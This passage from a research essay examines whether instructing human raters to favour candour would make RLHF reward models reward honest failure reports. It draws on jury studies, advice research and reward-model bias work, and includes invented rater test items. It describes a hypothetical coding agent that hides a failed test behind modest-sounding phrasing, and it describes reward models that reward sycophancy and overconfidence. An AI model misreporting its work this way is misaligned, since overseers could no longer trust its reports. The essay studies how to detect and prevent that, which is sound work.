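Researchers call New Jersey's wording the Henderson instructions, after the court case that led to it. Most later experiments found that it did not change verdicts. Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, tested it on 468 adults, who became more sceptical of the identification in general, but this did not affect their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, tested several variations on 452 people, and none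 affected verdicts. Bergold, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, had 79 juries deliberate on a re-enacted trial, and the instructions changed neither individual nor group verdicts. *Effects of jury warnings on perceptions of eyewitness credibility* (2025) found that warnings did not influence how jurors saw the witness.

Two rewritten warnings worked better. *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* (Jones and Penrod, 2018) tested one of them, which was revised to draw attention to the conditions in which the witness saw the offender. People who read it were more sensitive to those conditions than people who had no eyewitness instruction, while the original wording again had no effect.

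Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, tested short instructions that gave reasons for discounting a witness's confidence in court and considering their confidence at the police lineup instead. In the first study, with 1,614 people, the instructions reduced guilty votes, but this could have reflected general scepticism. The second study, with 2,911 people, compared witnesses who had been confident at the lineup with witnesses who hadn't. People were best at telling these witnesses apart when the instructions both gave reasons and told them directly what to consider.

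Garrett and colleagues' instruction directs jurors away from a misleading clue and towards a better one. An honesty-first instruction could do the same: "Ignore how sure the report sounds, because false reports often sound sure. Check each claim against the test log." This seems more promising than a long warning about overconfidence, but it has not been tested on raters.

### How jurors differ from raters

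Scepticism changes preference labels only when raters distrust one response more than the other. A juror judges a single case, so one who distrusts all eyewitnesses will acquit more often. But a rater who distrusts all AI responses equally still has to choose between two, and the distrust doesn't affect that choice. A warning about false confidence could easily affect it, since it gives raters a reason to distrust whichever response sounds surer.

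Jurors must also acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so every new doubt pushes them towards the same verdict. Raters have no such rule unless a company creates one, for instance by telling them to choose the more cautious response when unsure. A company that wants sensitivity should avoid that kind of tie-breaker.

Raters have some advantages over jurors. They may have a test log to consult, while jurors can't go back and observe the crime. Raters also judge many pairs and can learn from feedback, while a juror usually hears one case and never finds out whether the verdict was right. The jury experiments show that a warning can shift bias without improving sensitivity, but because of these differences, we can't infer from them how often this would happen with raters.

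### Why the source of a hedge matters

Even raters who reward hedges do some good if the AI hedges mainly when it is wrong. A puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much this condition matters. Each of the 210 participants saw one of five versions of an AI's conversations, decided whether to accept the AI's moves, and said how confident the AI sounded.

Two of the versions included hedges with the same wording but on different moves. In one, the researchers used the answer key to hedge only wrong moves. In the other, they hedged a move when the AI's own estimate was spread over many possible pieces.

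| What participants saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Correct moves accepted minus wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 85.5 | 0.7 points |
| Usual message and a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 21.5 points |
| Description, with hedges placed from the answer key | 58.5 | 37.3 points |
| Description, with hedges placed from the AI's own estimate | 56.6 | 10.0 points |
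| Usual message, with the board visible | 83.3 | 34.8 points |

The two kinds of hedge made the AI sound about equally unsure, but people judged its moves 27 points better when the hedges came from the answer key. That difference is too large to put down to chance. Hedges from the AI's own estimate also did worse than no hedges, though that difference could be chance.

The AI's own hedges were almost uninformative. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in that set of conversations. Acceptance of correct moves also dropped from 87% to 49% when the AI hedged, although the researchers didn't test that drop separately.

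Further tests on AI models suggest why the estimate was so poor. Adding lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely increased the models' stated uncertainty. The models often became confident in a similar wrong piece instead of the right one. An AI can therefore report its uncertainty faithfully and still hedge the wrong claims.

If raters reward hedges wherever they appear, training teaches the AI to hedge everywhere, and its hedges no longer help anyone find the errors. Rewarding hedges only where the evidence supports them would encourage the AI to hedge in the right places. The 37-point result did not come from preference labels. It shows how useful well-placed hedges could be, but no working system has the answer key.

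### People don't dislike all uncertainty

Research on advice suggests that people already distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, which counts against the objection's assumption that raters treat all cautious wording alike. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants made forecasts after receiving advice. Some advisors said they were "not sure". Others gave a range of outcomes, gave a probability, or called one event "more likely" than another.

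Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave ranges or probabilities or said "more likely". When choosing between two advisors, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples from sports forecasts, such as a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs would win, and notes one exception, which is that people disliked it when a confident advisor added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) followed up by adding confidence intervals to numerical forecasts. In all but one of those studies, participants were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it had an interval, though the difference wasn't always significant.

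For the date function, "I'm not sure this works" resembles the wording people disliked. "Eleven of the twelve tests pass, and the leap-year test fails" is also candid, but it is exact and sounds competent. Raters may prefer the second sentence with little persuasion, so an honesty-first instruction could ask them to reward answers that state specific limits and to give no credit for general self-doubt.

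However, the advice in the 2018 studies was always good, and nobody can know the result of a game in advance, whereas whether a test passed can be checked. Rude (2023), in a talk on expert forecasts, suggests that the kind of uncertainty people perceive might explain why they prefer overprecise experts in some studies and experts who give ranges in others. A rater might accept a 57% chance from a sports forecaster but think badly of an AI that doesn't know whether its own code runs.

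Confident sources can also lose their advantage when people discover their mistakes. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and that the less confident witness could then seem more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, a task with the same form as a rater's choice between two responses. They concluded that people trust confidence by default but stop relying on it alone once they can see whether it was justified.

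How people judge a confident advisor depends on whether they can see the advisor's mistakes. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional advisor. Some advisors were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and each kind could be accurate or inaccurate. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each guess. They gave confident but inaccurate advisors low credibility ratings.

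In a second study, information about the advisor's accuracy was either unavailable or cost money. Confident advisors now had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying the information when the advisor was more confident, so they checked least when a check could have exposed the worst errors. Raters without a log similarly lack easy access to information about accuracy.

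### Sounding honest

Writers can sound cautious without using hedges like "probably" or "I'm not sure". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* examines phrases that contrast a claim with something it is not, especially "rather than". Some disown a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", which can make a writer sound careful whether or not the work was careful.

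A general instruction to be honest changed the style of models' responses. In the paper's comparison of randomly assigned instructions, models told to be honest had 15% higher odds of using "rather than" and 34% higher odds of using "not X but Y" than models told to be helpful. A more specific instruction, to state an explicit level of confidence, did not increase the odds of either phrase.

Human raters, who had not received the models' instructions, also favoured "rather than". In the preference labels, responses containing the phrase had 1.37 times the odds of winning in HelpSteer2 and 1.24 times in its successor, HelpSteer3. At those odds, a response with the phrase would beat an equally long one without it about 58% of the time in HelpSteer2 and 55% in HelpSteer3. Four open reward models also scored sentences higher with a "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length.

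These findings fit the worry that training rewards honest-sounding wording, but the evidence is indirect. The models that received the honesty instruction date from 2023, and the effect was small. The analysis of human labels controls only for length, so the responses with "rather than" may have been better in other ways. In Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before it. Nobody tested whether an honesty-first instruction would make the raters favour the phrase more.

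A coding agent could exploit the same weakness. If its date function failed a leap-year test, it might describe the work as "a careful first step rather than a complete solution", which sounds modest but leaves out the failure.

### Control items for a proper test

In the control pairs described earlier, the agent succeeded and one report hedges for no reason. Those pairs wouldn't identify a rater who accepts modest phrases in place of an actual admission, so the invented examples below add pairs that would.

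| What happened | Report A | Report B | Correct choice | Choice of a rater who just favours caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-year test failed | "Eleven tests pass. I could not fix the leap-year failure." | "All twelve tests pass." | A | A |
| All tests passed | "All twelve tests pass." | "The tests pass, but leap years may still be broken." | A | B |
| Leap-year test failed | "The leap-year test fails." | "This is a first step rather than a complete solution." | A | B |
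| Leap-year test failed | "The leap-year test definitely fails." | "As far as I can tell, all twelve tests seem to pass." | A | B |
| All tests passed | "All twelve tests pass." | "All twelve tests pass. This is a careful fix rather than a quick patch." | Neither | B |

A rater who just favours cautious wording gets the first pair right and the next three wrong. The last pair has no correct choice, because the reports are equally honest. If the honesty-first instruction makes raters choose B more often in that pair, it has made them favour a style.

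The neutral instruction should be as long as the honesty-first one and discuss the same kind of reports. Otherwise the study would have the same problem as the New Jersey experiment, where jurors who heard the warning also spent three times as long listening to instructions. Half of the raters in each group should have the test log, to show whether the instruction improves sensitivity only when raters can check the reports.

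## How many raters must comply before a reward model favours candour?

The proportion depends on how often compliant raters choose the candid response and how often other raters do. Nobody appears to have measured either rate, but suppose compliant raters chose it 80% of the time and the others 35%. A third of the raters would then have to comply for the candid response to win half of its comparisons. Even that may not be enough to make the trained model candid, since its behaviour also depends on which responses raters compared and how hard the developer trains it.

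### From wins to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Developers fit the scores so that the raters' recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a single pair with many labels, turning the formula round gives the score gap:

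score gap = ln(share of wins ÷ share of losses)

A candid response that wins 40% of its comparisons gets a score gap of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60), or about −0.41, while one that wins 55% gets ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about +0.20. An instruction that raised candid wins on matched pairs from 40% to 55% would raise the gap by 0.61 and reverse its sign. Only the gap is meaningful. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can't reveal absolute scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged.

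The sign matters because the developer then trains the language model to score higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which training multiplies the odds of writing one response instead of another by e^(β × score gap). Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that a model is equally likely to write the candid report and the false one before training:

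| Candid wins among raters | Candid reports after gentle training (β = 1) | Candid reports after strong training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |

Strong training can turn a narrow majority of labels into nearly uniform behaviour, but candour can remain rare if the model almost never admitted failure before training. If it wrote the candid report once in 1,000 attempts before training, strong training with a 55% win share would raise that to only about 7 in 1,000.

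### The compliance threshold

Let q be the share of labels that come from compliant raters, c the rate at which those raters choose the candid response, and n the rate at which the others do:

candid win share = q × c + (1 − q) × n

Setting the win share to 50% gives the threshold:

q = (50% − n) ÷ (c − n)

With c at 80% and n at 35%, q is 15 ÷ 45, or one third. The threshold moves a long way when either figure changes. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

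| | Compliant raters choose candid 60% of the time | 80% of the time | 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others choose candid 20% of the time | 75% must comply | 50% | 40% |
| Others choose candid 35% of the time | 60% must comply | 33% | 25% |
| Others choose candid 45% of the time | 33% must comply | 14% | 10% |

If compliant raters choose the candid response less than half the time, no amount of compliance is enough to make the reward model favour candour. In the earlier example where raters noticed only one hidden error in ten, the candid response won just 37% of the time even with perfect compliance.

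The formula counts labels rather than raters, and careful raters may produce fewer labels each. If raters who skip the test log judge three pairs for every one a careful rater judges, as in the earlier pay example, 60% of raters would have to comply to supply a third of the labels.

Compliant raters might misread the instruction and prefer unwarranted hedges too. If they chose the unwarranted hedge in 80% of control pairs and other raters chose it in 30%, the reward model would favour unwarranted hedges as well as candour once compliant raters supplied more than 40% of the labels.

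### When winning half is not enough

The threshold works for one pair of responses, but a reward model scores many. Shapira and colleagues show that weak training favours the kind of response with the higher average score, which may not be the kind that wins most comparisons. Suppose raters compare one false report with ten candid ones. Nine of the candid reports are well written, and each wins 56% of the time, a gap of +0.24. The tenth is so curt that it wins only 5% of the time, a gap of −2.94. Candid reports win 50.9% of all comparisons, but their average gap is −0.08. A few very unattractive candid responses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins.

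A pool of raters with different standards creates another difficulty. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if the labels don't record which standard each rater used, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that, in effect, ranks each response by its average share of wins against the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters comply and 40% prefer any claim of success to an admission of failure:

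| | Candid report | Polished false report | Clumsy false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant raters' ranking (60%) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Other raters' ranking (40%) | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Average share of wins | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The candid report beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the polished false report gets the highest score because every rater prefers it to the clumsy one. In this invented case, more than two thirds of raters would have to comply before the candid report scored highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same weakness in general terms. A developer who wants to reward candour should therefore be wary of including many false reports that are easy to beat in the comparisons.

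### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Raters' labels also contain mistakes, and Wu ran experiments on both raters and the reward models trained on their labels. In the human experiment, 50 online participants each judged 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed participants a new page with the response they had selected and asked them to justify their choice. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the other response instead, under a heading that labelled it as the participant's choice.

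Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 pointed out none of their four. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown a different answer that confused Lucifer with a planet, and praised that answer as specific and accurate.

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, when an ordinary platform would already have saved the right label. Participants also couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their reasons. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the justification still matched the response they had originally picked, so some people remembered their choice without objecting to the swap. In 21% it matched the substitute, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels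 only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign of noise.

AI judges had a different weakness. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the opposite response, nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, though one did in 33%. But when Wu described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the thirteen models with usable results had a median acceptance rate of 91.4%.

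Wu then trained reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. Wu measured the reward signal as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses in a separate test set. The signal fell by half when 16.3% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. These rates exclude any errors already in the dataset, and both models were small by current standards.

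Accuracy did not reflect much of the damage. The smaller model picked the human-preferred response only 0.9 percentage points less often with 10% of labels swapped, and 4.5 points less often with 30% swapped. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. Random swaps pull every win share towards 50%, which shrinks the score gaps but doesn't reverse them unless more than half of the labels are swapped. For a close pair, the formula predicts that the gap halves when 25% of labels are swapped, which lies between Wu's two results.

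Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. With half of the labels swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones. The corrupted reward model's own scores still kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Random errors also gave surface features more influence. The correlation between response length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

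### Random errors and a shared lean

Wu swapped labels without regard to which response sounded more confident, so the errors mostly cancelled out. Raters who prefer confident responses make errors in the same direction, so Wu's result doesn't show that a reward model can tolerate one rater in six ignoring the honesty rule.

Suppose a candid response would win 60% of comparisons if everyone judged carefully, and that something goes wrong with 20% of the labels:

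| Invented problem | Labels that change | Candid win share | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | +0.41 |
| Random swaps | 20% | 56% | +0.24 |
| Affected labels all go to the confident response | 12% | 48% | −0.08 |

The shared lean changes fewer labels than the random swaps do, because some of the labels it affects would have favoured the confident response anyway. But it reverses the result, while the random swaps only weaken it.

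Wu also compared swaps in the clearest 30% of pairs with swaps in the closest 30%. Swaps in the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, but those in the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. This is a concern for honesty rules, because tone and polish probably have the most influence when two responses are otherwise close. However, these swaps did not consistently favour confident responses either, so they don't test the effect of a lean towards confidence.

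Collecting more labels reduces the random error but doesn't change the raters' shared lean. With 100 independent labels, the 48% in the table would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the company couldn't tell which response raters preferred. With 10,000 labels, the margin would shrink to 1 point, and the company would be confident that the candid response loses.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under prolonged strain might come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of labels came from strained raters, and strain made those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response, its overall win share would rise by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15). Collecting more labels would not remove this shift. This is a hypothesis with made-up numbers and no human data. The same arithmetic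 would apply to a shared taste for confident wording.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider groups of raters whose judgments are similar because they work under the same conditions. By a standard formula, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The similarity makes a bias harder to measure but doesn't change its average size, and checking whether raters agree won't remove it.

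The formal work they cite, by Shapira and colleagues, concerns a bias towards agreeing with users. It assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and its main result is that a shared bias can survive both. Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user held a mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. Choosing the top-scoring response from a larger set increased agreement with the mistake on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where corrections scored higher. None of these tests changed the instructions human raters received.

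### Would different labels produce a different model?

A company that raised the share of comparisons won by candid responses from 40% to 55% would still have to show that its reward model had changed along with its labels. A reward model has to infer why a response won. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM in which a short answer named the wrong South African president. The preferred answer named the right one, then warned that its information might be out of date. The rater may have rewarded the correct name, the extra detail or the caveat, and the label doesn't record which.

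Older results show how far a reward model can depart from the labels. In the data that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedged responses won 47% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only −0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The open reward model scored hedged answers 5.89 points lower than plain ones, which gives a hedged answer less than a 1% chance of winning. The comparisons involved different questions and weren't matched, so the figures don't measure amplification precisely, but the difference is large.

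Newer reward models still penalise hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. All five reward models they tested scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Three of the five came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which had given its annotators guidelines and search tools, so better annotation in general doesn't guarantee that a reward model will score hedged answers fairly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also found that reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whether or not the response had originally been the preferred one.

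Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty without collecting new labels, by removing the part of the model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. They also found that several newer models, whose developers had tried to stop them rewarding long answers, now penalised correct answers for being long. An honesty-first instruction could overcorrect in the same way and produce a reward model that penalises justified confidence.

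A search found no study that trained models on labels gathered under honesty-first and neutral instructions. A few studies did train models on labels gathered under other instructions:

- **Helpfulness or harmlessness.** Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the two halves of HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. The instructions weren't the only difference, though. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers asked for help in one half and tried to provoke harmful responses in the other.
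- **One judgment or two.** For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69.0% and 66.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall judgment. Models trained on the separate labels also improved more in harmlessness, but the training method had changed as well.
- **Rules in a driving game.** Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions, which makes theirs the best-controlled comparison.

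In the driving game, changes in people's choices were a poor guide to what a program learned from them, because training in partial return shifted choices without helping the program. In the spaceship game, training in regret didn't measurably shift choices, yet a program that learned from them played almost perfectly more often than one that learned from the control group's choices. The researchers judged these differences in learning from graphs, without a statistical test.

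The mixed labels in HH-RLHF also suggest a way to detect uneven compliance. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two sets combined. A similar drop after a company introduced an honesty-first instruction might show that some raters followed it and others didn't, even if nobody had recorded which.

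To test whether the instruction changes a model, a company could train two reward models on the same pairs, using labels from a different randomly assigned group of raters for each. It could then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, give both copies tasks they can't complete, and count how often each one admits it.
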